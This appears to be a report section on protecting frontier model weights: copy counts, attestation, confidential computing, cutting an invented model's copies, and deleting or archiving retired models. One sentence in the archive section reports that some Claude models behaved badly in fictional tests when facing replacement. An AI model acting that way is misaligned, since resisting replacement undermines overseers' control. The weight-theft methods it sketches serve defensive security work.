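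RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 facilities for running finished models. The design divides each facility into strictly separated parts joined by data diodes, which carry data in only one direction. Engineers would use mathematical proofs to check the most sensitive components and the rules for how the parts communicate.

RAND believes that developers can build these centres today with proven technology, although in 2024 it called SL5 unattainable. It probably changed its view because the task is narrower. A centre that only runs finished models can use fixed software, few connections and very few staff, which a research laboratory could not tolerate. The same restrictions make the centres unsuitable for most commercial services. For example, fixed software would frustrate a customer who expected a new model every few months. RAND recommends the centres for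 national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

### Fewer places to monitor

Keeping weights in a few places could also help governments check how others use a model. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider how countries that distrust each other could verify an agreement on AI. If the agreement required a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons, inspectors would need to know about every running copy of the model and confirm that each one uses the filter. They could not verify compliance if even one copy were unknown to them.

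In their view, the most promising solution is to confine the weights to a few monitored locations, such as the data centre where the developer trained the model. They estimate that this would take one to five years to develop. Text could still leave these sites, so the developer could still run a public service. But inspectors would have to watch every serving site, which is far easier with two sites than with 17.

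A developer or its government may try to hide a copy of the weights, whereas ordinary security is designed for developers that want to protect them. Inspectors therefore can't rely on the developer's own register or guards. Scher and Thiergart want security strong enough to stop insiders, including the developer itself, and suggest that countries could work on it together.

They also consider ways to monitor a model without confining all of its weights. One speculative idea is to run a small part of the model, perhaps a single layer, in a monitored centre and the rest anywhere. Nobody could then use the model without the centre's help unless they reproduced the missing layer, which earlier results on repairing damaged models suggest might be possible. Another idea is to put controls on nearly all the world's AI chips. They estimate that this would take two to six years and would probably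 fail for a model small enough to run on consumer hardware.

| Proposal | Where weights may be | Does it cover public serving? |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, SL1 | Mostly with standard cloud providers | Yes |
| RAND, SL2 | Servers only | Yes |
| RAND, SL3 | A few centrally managed locations | Yes, on machines that no other organisation shares |
| RAND, SL4 | Protected setups with limited output | In principle, but the suggested limit is too low for heavy traffic |
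| RAND, SL5 | An isolated network, except in production | Not without further research |
| Thiergart and colleagues | Enclaves, each in one facility | No |
| RAND, secure inference centres | Purpose-built SL5 facilities | No, only selected users |
| Scher and Thiergart | A few monitored locations | Yes, if inspectors can monitor every serving site |

None of these proposals binds a developer. Policies such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tie security to a model's abilities, but RAND found in 2024 that such policies did not yet contain concrete plans for security measures. Both companies have since signed the EU code's registry commitment, which sets no limit on the number of places where weights are kept. Senior security staff from both companies contributed to the draft SL5 Standard, but Thiergart and colleagues caution that contributors don't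 necessarily endorse it. Thiergart and colleagues aim only to ensure that a developer could reach SL5 within six months of deciding to.

### Making copies useless elsewhere

A developer that must keep many copies of the weights can try to ensure that only approved machines can use them. Encryption does this for stored and cached copies, as long as a thief doesn't also get the key. But a serving machine needs the key to run the model, so the developer needs a way to give the key only to approved machines.

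#### Releasing keys to approved machines

Attestation lets a developer limit decryption of model weights to genuine chips running approved software. The manufacturer builds a secret identity key into each accelerator. When the accelerator starts, it calculates a fingerprint of its software, signs it with a protected key, and sends the result to the developer's key service. The service checks that the chip is genuine and the software is on the approved list. It releases the decryption key only if both checks pass, and in a form that only that chip can open. A thief who copied the encrypted file to another machine would fail the check.

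The whole fleet then depends on the key service. If it stops, running copies carry on, but no machine can start a new one. The developer can guard against this by running the service in several places, although each place is another target. An intruder who could add a machine to the approved list would not need to break the encryption.

RAND describes a stricter arrangement for SL4 in which the key is created inside the protected hardware and never leaves it. A stolen file is then useless even to someone who controls the key service. But if that hardware fails, nobody can read the file, so the developer also needs a copy that isn't tied to a particular machine, which it can encrypt again for new hardware.

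#### Confidential computing

Decrypting weights inside a chip protects them only if outsiders can't read the chip's memory. Confidential computing runs a program in a protected area of a processor, which is meant to be closed even to the machine's owner. The experts in RAND's study overwhelmingly agreed that it was an important next step, though it was not ready for production in mid-2024. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields, who ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among priorities for AI security.

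For confidential computing to protect weights, RAND requires the hardware to resist physical attack and to run only approved, signed code that outputs nothing except the model's answers. Today's products fall short of the first condition. According to Jain and colleagues, these products control who may read the accelerator's main memory but don't encrypt its contents, because the chip needs the weights faster than encryption would allow. Someone who attached a probe to the hardware might therefore read the weights. Thiergart and colleagues add that commercial products are not designed to resist physical attacks. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation also depends on a protected area in the server's main processor, so a flaw there could expose the accelerator.

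The condition about code is hard to meet because a program may consist of many small operations, each harmless on its own, that an attacker can run in a harmful order. One operation might copy a block of weights to a temporary area, and another might send that area's contents out as if they were an answer. Thiergart and colleagues see promise in a research design called Ascend-CC, in which the accelerator's built-in software checks that operations run in an approved order. Alternatively, the developer can merge many operations into larger ones and verify that these can't leak weights, alone or in combination. This avoids waiting for chip makers to add new features, which can take years, but makes the developer's software more complicated.

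Every machine that handles the weights also has to support confidential computing. If a copy is spread over 18 machines, as in one of DeepSeek's writing units, a single machine without it leaves part of the copy unprotected. Jain and colleagues estimate that confidential computing adds about 10 to 20 per cent to delay, and believe that most models run without it today. If each copy's throughput fell in proportion, the invented developer would need 100 to 200 more loaded copies to do the work of its present 1,000. The protection may be worth having, but it can increase the number of copies.

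#### Secure weight hardware

Developers could also seal the weights in special hardware. Banks keep encryption keys in hardware security modules, sealed devices that use a key on request but never reveal it. In 2024, RAND recommended developing similar devices for AI models, and the experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a tamper-proof module for weights eighth in importance.

The difficulty is scale. An encryption key is a few dozen bytes and takes little computing to use, while the invented model's build is 1 TB and needs a machine full of accelerators. A module that performed the whole calculation would be about as large as a server, and engineers would still need to cool it and replace broken parts without giving attackers a way in. A smaller module could hold only part of the model, and it would have to keep up with the hardware running the rest.

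#### Memory obfuscation

Jain and colleagues propose a software measure that developers could add to existing machines. Serving software normally stores weights in long, continuous blocks of memory and reads them in a predictable order. A thief who obtains a raw memory dump can use this regularity to work out where each layer begins and reassemble the model. An earlier attack, TunnelS, showed that a machine outside the service could extract an accelerator's memory during idle moments on its connection, without interrupting the model.

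Jain and colleagues' program, CloakLM, shuffles the weights, scatters them across memory and restricts traffic between the accelerator and the rest of the machine. The serving software has a record of where the weights are, so it can still run the model normally. The researchers report almost no loss of speed in tests on Llama and Qwen models.

The protection depends on keeping that record from the thief. Someone who takes over the serving machine's operating system can read it, and CloakLM isn't designed to stop such an attacker. All the weights are still in memory, so a patient thief might also work out the order of the pieces. Jain and colleagues present the method as a way to make theft harder, and intend developers to use it alongside confidential computing.

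Encryption can make a stolen disk nearly useless to a thief, but the methods for protecting a running model still have known gaps. A developer that relies on these methods should therefore also count the machines that can obtain the decryption key, because a thief could still find usable weights there.

### Cutting the invented model's copies

The invented model has 3,001 recorded copies at 17 sites. Its developer now removes the cached copies, discards most of the old checkpoints and merges its five serving regions into two.

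**Removing the caches** eliminates 1,404 copies. Of these, 404 are on machines that belong to the cloud partners and the isolated site, so those organisations have to agree. Removal protects most against theft from disks that are lost, discarded or sent for repair. It protects much less against an intruder in a running data centre, who can still reach the loaded copies.

Removing the caches makes machines slower to start. Suppose each machine's disk can supply 10 GB a second. With caches, all the machines can read the 1 TB build at the same time, in 100 seconds. Without them, the 500 machines in a merged region would have to fetch 500 TB from the regional store after a power cut, which would take 83 minutes if the store can send 100 GB a second. Passing the weights from machine to machine, as Zhu and colleagues did within a rack, could shorten the wait considerably if the network between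 racks is fast enough. As a compromise, the developer might also keep caches on a tenth of the machines in each region.

**Discarding old checkpoints** leaves 10 of the 84 versions, spaced about a week apart. If the developer later finds that bad data entered the training run, it may have to repeat up to a week of training to get back to where the fault began, instead of a day at most with daily checkpoints. Researchers who study how abilities develop will also have fewer versions to compare.

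The developer keeps nine of the ten checkpoints at both the training site and the second site. The oldest has only one copy because its backup failed and the developer doesn't consider it worth a second attempt. That leaves 19 checkpoint copies, 148 fewer than before. Keeping everything at one site would eliminate another nine copies, but a fire there could destroy every checkpoint along with the original set of finished weights.

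**Merging five regions into two** removes three regional stores and three sites. The 1,000 loaded copies move to the two remaining regions, because the developer still has as many users to serve. Some of those users are now further from a data centre, so they wait slightly longer for answers. If a law or contract requires their data to stay in a region that has closed, the developer can't serve them.

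Outages also become more serious. Worldwide demand peaks at 3 million tokens a second. If one of the five regions fails, the other four have 800 copies and can generate 4 million tokens a second, which is enough to meet the peak. If one of the two merged regions fails at the peak, the other has 500 copies and can generate only 2.5 million, so a sixth of the demand goes unmet. To meet peak demand during such a failure, each merged region would need 600 copies. The developer would then have fewer sites but 200 more loaded copies than it started with.

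It decides to accept the risk of an outage and stay at 1,000.

| Invented model | Before | Removed | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored copies | 186 | 151 | 35 |
| Cached copies | 1,404 | 1,404 | 0 |
| Loaded copies | 1,411 | 0 | 1,411 |
| All copies | 3,001 | 1,555 | 1,446 |
| Sites | 17 | 3 | 14 |
| Custodians | 5 | 0 | 5 |

More than half of the copies are gone, but all five organisations still hold the weights. All but 35 of the remaining copies are loaded, and loaded copies are the hardest to protect with encryption. The developer could probably do without some of them. If it planned only for normal days, two merged regions would need between 750 and 1,000 copies. The lower figure would cover the worldwide peak with spares, and the upper figure is the present number.

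### What a cut buys

The effect on the risk of theft depends mainly on which sites close. Suppose that an intruder has a 1 per cent chance of stealing the weights from any one of 16 ordinary sites in a given year, and a 10 per cent chance at one weak site. These figures are invented, and nobody has published good estimates for real sites. If the chances are independent, the risk of at least one theft is

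1 − 0.99¹⁶ × 0.90 = 23.4 per cent

The second column of the table applies the same formula to several changes. The third column shows the results if all the ordinary sites run the same software and their entire 1 per cent risk comes from a single flaw that would compromise them all at once.

| Change (invented risks) | Yearly risk if sites are independent (%) | Yearly risk if ordinary sites share one flaw (%) |
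|---|---|---|
| Keep all 17 sites | 23.4 | 10.9 |
| Close three ordinary sites | 21.0 | 10.9 |
| Raise the weak site to the ordinary standard | 15.7 | 1.0 |
| Close the weak site | 14.9 | 1.0 |
| Close the weak site and three ordinary ones | 12.2 | 1.0 |

Merging the regions closes three ordinary sites, which lowers the risk by only 2.4 points even if the sites are independent. Closing the weak site lowers it by 8.5 points, and the developer would have to close 11 ordinary sites to lower it more. Raising the weak site to the ordinary standard reduces the risk almost as much as closing it, and may be the better choice if users depend on the site.

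If the sites share software, closing three ordinary ones doesn't reduce the risk, because an attacker who finds a flaw can use it at any of the other 13. Real fleets are probably somewhere between the two columns, because sites have different guards and staff, but a developer usually runs the same serving software and login system everywhere. Time spent finding flaws in that software may reduce the risk more than closing another site.

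The total risk is lower in the third column because the ordinary sites fail together or not at all, which gives a thief fewer separate chances. So a developer shouldn't run different software at every site merely for variety, because that gives a thief more flaws to choose from.

Variety does help where an attacker has to get through several defences in a row, so Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices from different suppliers, one after the other, on every link between facilities. RAND applies the same principle to whole layers of defence, asking for two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, each of which should hold even if all the others fail.

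The calculation misses some benefits. It treats a site with one copy and a site with a thousand as equally risky, so removing 1,404 caches appears to change nothing. It also assumes that the merged regions are no more tempting to attackers than the old ones, although each now has 500 loaded copies and half of the developer's own traffic.

Even so, it gives the developer a sensible order of work, starting with finding the weak site. If that is the government tester's building, moving the tests to a dedicated endpoint would remove the need to keep weights there, without affecting users. The tester would then have to send its questions to machines that the developer controls, which a weapons laboratory might refuse to do. If it does, the developer could offer to help pay for better security at the tester's site, which by these figures would reduce the risk more than three times as much as merging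 the regions did.

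## Deleting or archiving the copies of a retired model

When a company retires a model, some users lose access, but the weights may stay where they are. A developer that wants to erase them has to delete copies in several kinds of storage and persuade other organisations to delete theirs. It may also have good reasons to keep one or two copies.

### Stages of retirement

A developer can withdraw a model from its own products, the API, and cloud partners' services, and it can delete the weights. These steps can be months apart, and many developers may never take the last one.

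OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and its coding tool Codex on 14 October 2026, but that developers could still use it through the API, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex*. Codex users who sign in with an API key instead of a subscription can also keep using the model. Amazon also listed GPT-5.5 on Bedrock in September. The change should reduce the number of loaded copies as ChatGPT's traffic moves to newer models, but it gives neither company a reason to delete its stored copies.

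OpenAI withdrew an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 and left the API unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). The company had already withdrawn GPT-4o once, when it released GPT-5, and brought it back after some paying users asked for more time. A developer can restore a model only while somebody still has the weights, so it should wait a few months after a withdrawal before deleting any copies.

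According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model from its API, and three months for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timetable. A developer can use the notice period to agree deletion dates with its partners, some of which set their own retirement dates.

Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, according to its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. It was the first Anthropic model to go through the company's full retirement process, which includes keeping the weights. The word "retired" doesn't show whether any copies are left, so a register should record the stage of retirement separately for each custodian.

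### How deletion works for each kind of copy

Deleting a file usually removes only the computer's note of where the file is. The data stays on the disk until something overwrites it. NIST, the US standards agency, revised its guidance on this problem in 2025. In the July draft of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025) describe three levels of erasure:

- **Clear** overwrites the data with ordinary write commands, which stops someone who has only ordinary access to the device.
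- **Purge** makes recovery infeasible even for an advanced laboratory, but may leave the device usable.
- **Destroy** does the same and ruins the device, for example by melting or burning it.

A thief who wants frontier weights may well have an advanced laboratory, so a developer should purge or destroy the storage media. The table applies this to the places where copies are found. It describes how these storage systems commonly work, but products differ.

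| Where the copy is | What can survive an ordinary deletion | How to finish the job |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator or main memory | The weights, until another program overwrites them or the power goes off | Overwrite the memory or cut the power, then delete any crash reports that saved its contents to disk |
| Cache on a local disk | Data in parts of the disk that ordinary commands can't reach | Use the drive's built-in erase command |
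| Object store | Older versions, unfinished uploads and replicas in other regions | Delete every version in every region |
| Snapshot | The whole file | Delete every snapshot that includes it |
| Backup disk or tape | The whole file, until the backup expires | Destroy the backup's key or the tape itself |

Solid-state drives, which serving machines often use for their caches, are hard to overwrite fully because they contain spare flash memory and move data around to spread the wear. Chandramouli and Hibbard give the example of a drive with 1,024 GB of memory that shows its user only 900 GB. The other 124 GB may hold old data that no ordinary command can overwrite. This data would usually be a fragment of a model too small to count as a copy, but a compressed version might fit. The drive's own erase command can reach the hidden area if the manufacturer implemented it correctly.

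Using an erasure method on the wrong kind of device can leave all the data intact. A strong magnet can purge an older magnetic disk or tape if it is powerful enough for that device, but it is unlikely to erase flash memory. Overwriting a disk many times used to be a common precaution, but it adds very little protection. Chandramouli and Hibbard also advise against shredding for all but the least sensitive data, because storage has become so dense that a small piece can hold a lot of data.

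Deleting files from an object store can be difficult because object stores are designed to protect customers from accidental deletion. Some keep older versions of a file and also let a customer lock it so that nobody can delete it before a set date. A developer should check for locks before promising a deletion date.

If an engineer restores a failed server from last month's backup tape, the restored files may include weights that the developer has since deleted everywhere else. The register should therefore keep the hashes of deleted copies so that the nightly scan can still identify any that are restored.

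### Destroying the key

If the developer encrypted the weights before storing them, destroying the key makes every copy of the encrypted file unreadable, including copies in forgotten snapshots and backups. Chandramouli and Hibbard call this cryptographic erase and count it as a form of purging. It typically takes a fraction of a second, whereas overwriting 2 TB at 2 GB a second takes about 17 minutes. In cloud storage it may be the only way to purge data, because customers can't reach the physical disks.

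Cryptographic erase fails if a readable version of the weights exists anywhere. Every loaded copy is readable while the model runs, so someone could still write its weights to a disk after the key is destroyed. The developer should stop the loaded copies before destroying the key. Unencrypted data may also remain on a device if somebody stored it there before turning encryption on. Chandramouli and Hibbard warn against relying on cryptographic erase if this happened, or if nobody knows whether it did.

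Destroying the key also fails if another copy of it exists, perhaps in a backup or with staff who have emergency access. Key services often encrypt a file's key with a second "wrapping" key to store it safely. Destroying the wrapping key is then enough, but only if no other wrapping key opens the same file. A developer that made one for daily use and one for emergencies has to destroy both.

If one key encrypts both the archive and the copies the developer wants to delete, destroying that key also makes the archive unreadable, so each stored copy should have its own key from the start. The developer should also allow for delays, since cloud key services commonly wait days or weeks before destroying a key in case the request was a mistake.

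Many developers will depend on a cloud company's key management service. According to NIST, the final version of its guidelines, published in September 2025, clarifies when cryptographic erase may rely on a key that someone else manages. A developer could also require partners to fetch the key to their stored build from the developer's own service. When the contract ended, the developer would not need the partner's help to make those stored copies unreadable, although any decrypted copy the partner had made would survive.

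### Evidence of deletion

Chandramouli and Hibbard distinguish verification, which checks whether the erasure finished without errors, from validation, which determines whether it removed the data. A deletion record should cover both. For example, running a solid-state drive through a working magnetic eraser could pass verification but fail validation.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it can't rule out |
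|---|---|---|
| Deletion and key-service logs | Someone gave the command and the system completed it | Copies in systems that these logs don't cover, or false entries by an administrator |
| Custodian's certificate | A named person accepts responsibility for deleting the listed copies | Copies that the custodian has forgotten or hidden |
| Hardware attestation | A genuine machine now runs approved software that doesn't load the model | Files on its disks, and copies it sent elsewhere earlier |
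| Inspection | The disks that the inspector examined are blank or destroyed | Disks that nobody showed the inspector |

A useful deletion certificate lists the device's serial number, the method, the tool and its version, the checks done afterward, and the name and signature of the person who did those checks. If a partner writes only that it has "deleted the model", an auditor has nothing to check.

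An auditor can test a single machine more strictly by disconnecting it from the network, filling all its accessible storage with random data and then reading the data back. Random data can't be compressed, so if it all comes back correctly, there was no room left for the weights, except in a drive's hidden area. Writing 10 TB at 1 GB a second takes almost three hours, and reading it back takes just as long, so the test suits a sample of machines better than a whole fleet.

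All this evidence concerns copies that somebody has already identified. Chandramouli and Hibbard similarly note that if an organisation loses track of its storage devices, its certificates show that it erased particular devices but not that it erased all of them. Completeness tests on the register, such as planted files and independent searches, can make an unknown copy less likely. But evidence from the places a developer knows about cannot prove that no other copy exists.

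### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered several companies to delete models built with improperly obtained data, a remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (Sokler, Hecht and colleagues, 2024) traces the remedy from the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica in 2019 to the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023. None of these cases involved a frontier model, but they show what evidence a regulator has accepted.

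The 2021 case against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, is the best documented. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 90 days to delete any model developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from the app's users. This definition would cover fine-tuned versions of a model as well as exact copies and, on a natural reading, distilled versions too.

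The company had to confirm the deletion in a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, and submit a sworn compliance report after a year. It also had to keep records showing compliance. The FTC could demand further reports, due within ten days, and interview staff who agreed. If another law or a court required the company to keep a model, the company had to identify the model and the legal reason. Once that reason ended, it had 30 days to swear that it had deleted the model.

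The order didn't require a list of copies or a technical inspection by an outsider. In January 2022 the company, by then renamed Paravision, reported under oath that it had deleted the models. Its statement carries weight because lying could bring criminal charges, but it falls short of the proof that Sokler and colleagues take it to be that FTC orders have destroyed algorithms. After a privacy group's request, the FTC also agreed to make the compliance report public, according to World Privacy Forum's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case*.

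An executive at a frontier developer would find such a statement much harder to sign, because partners may hold hundreds of copies that the developer can't see. The executive would probably want a sworn statement from each partner first. But the FTC may not issue many more of these orders. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, quote Commissioner Mark Meador as saying such deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures".

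### Reasons to keep an archive

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of future models it uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went beyond anything he had seen at other AI laboratories.

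Anthropic gives several reasons for keeping the weights of retired models. Some users value a particular model even when a better one is available, and researchers want to compare old models with new ones. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models behaved badly when they faced replacement and had no other way to object, and Anthropic hopes that making retirement less final will make this less likely. Its most speculative reason is that models may have experiences or preferences that matter morally. Keeping the weights also lets the company bring a model back, which it hopes to do at some point, according to its *Model deprecations*.

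There are also more ordinary reasons to keep a retired model. Other scientists can't repeat an experiment on a model that no longer exists. Investigators of an incident may need to run the exact version involved to see whether it behaves the same way. A court may order a company to preserve a model as evidence, and deleting it could then be an offence.

These reasons justify keeping only one or two copies. Besides the weights, an archive needs the model's architecture, the table that converts text into numbers, and software that can run the model. In 20 years the original accelerators will probably be gone, and an engineer with only the weights would have to reconstruct the rest.

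Anthropic calls its promise a "small and low-cost first step". Storage is certainly low-cost. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, storing two 2 TB copies costs $960 a year. Guarding them can cost far more. A guard post staffed day and night needs about five people, so at $80,000 per person, one post at each of two sites would cost $800,000 a year. The extra cost is small if the copies share a building that the developer already guards for newer models. It would become large if the company shrank or closed its other facilities, when it could least afford it. Anthropic's promise covers only the company's lifetime and doesn't settle who would guard the weights after that.

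Even a small yearly risk adds up over decades. If each of two sites had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of theft a year, the chance of at least one theft in 30 years would be 1 − 0.999⁶⁰, or 5.8 per cent. At 1 per cent a year, it would be 45 per cent. The harm from a theft should shrink, though, as newer models overtake the old one. Once anyone can download a more capable model, the archive may need little more protection than other confidential files. A developer should therefore review the protection every year instead of planning for 30 years of the strictest security. A signatory to the EU code would still have its security duties for as long as it kept a non-exempt archive.

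The archive's keys need as much planning as its files. If each of two sites stores the key to the other's copy, a thief would have to break into both, but a fire at either would destroy one copy and the only key to the other. A standard technique avoids this by splitting each key into three parts, any two of which can restore it. Each site stores one part of each key, and a third location stores the remaining parts. At least one readable copy then survives a fire at any one location, and a thief still has to break into two.

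### The invented model's retirement

After the cuts in the last section, the invented model has 35 stored copies and 1,411 loaded ones. Its developer now ends the service everywhere and keeps two archive copies. One is the original 2 TB set of finished weights at the training site. The other is the identical 2 TB set of 16-bit weights from the newest checkpoint at the second site. The developer deletes the checkpoint's other 12 TB.

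Before deleting anything else, the developer encrypts both archive copies with new keys, removes the old versions, and loads each archive copy on a test machine to confirm that it works.

| Invented model | Copies to delete | Who deletes them | Method | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training site, checkpoints | 10 stored | Developer | Destroy the keys, then delete files and snapshots | Key-service log and storage scan |
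| Training site, test clusters | 3 stored, 6 loaded | Developer | Stop the model, cut the power, use the drives' erase commands | Scheduler list and erasure results by serial number |
| Second site, checkpoints | 8 stored | Developer | Destroy the keys, then delete the backups | Key-service log and backup catalogue |
| Two serving regions | 2 stored, 1,000 loaded | Developer | Stop the model, clear memory, destroy the keys, delete every version | Scheduler list, key-service log and storage scan |
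| Government tester | 1 stored, 1 loaded | Tester | Stop the model, destroy the disks | Signed certificate and a witness from the developer |
| First cloud partner | 4 stored, 200 loaded | First cloud company | Stop the model, clear memory, destroy the keys, delete every version | Sworn statement, logs and an auditor's sample |
| Second cloud partner | 4 stored, 200 loaded | Second cloud company | As for the first | As for the first |
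| Isolated site | 1 stored, 4 loaded | Government operator | Stop the model, cut the power, burn or melt the disks on site | Signed certificate with serial numbers |
| Total | 33 stored, 1,411 loaded | 5 custodians | | |

That leaves two copies at two sites under one custodian. The developer can check 1,029 of the 1,444 deletions on its own systems. It depends on four other organisations to confirm the other 415, and at the isolated site it may get only the certificate.

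The table leaves out two remaining problems. The developer removed 1,404 cached copies earlier, but if the machines merely deleted those files, parts of the build may still be on their drives. The developer should have every drive that held a cache erased before anyone sells, returns or sends it for repair. The register also still lists research storage as "not yet searched". Until someone searches that storage, the developer can report that it has accounted for every recorded copy, but not that only two copies remain.
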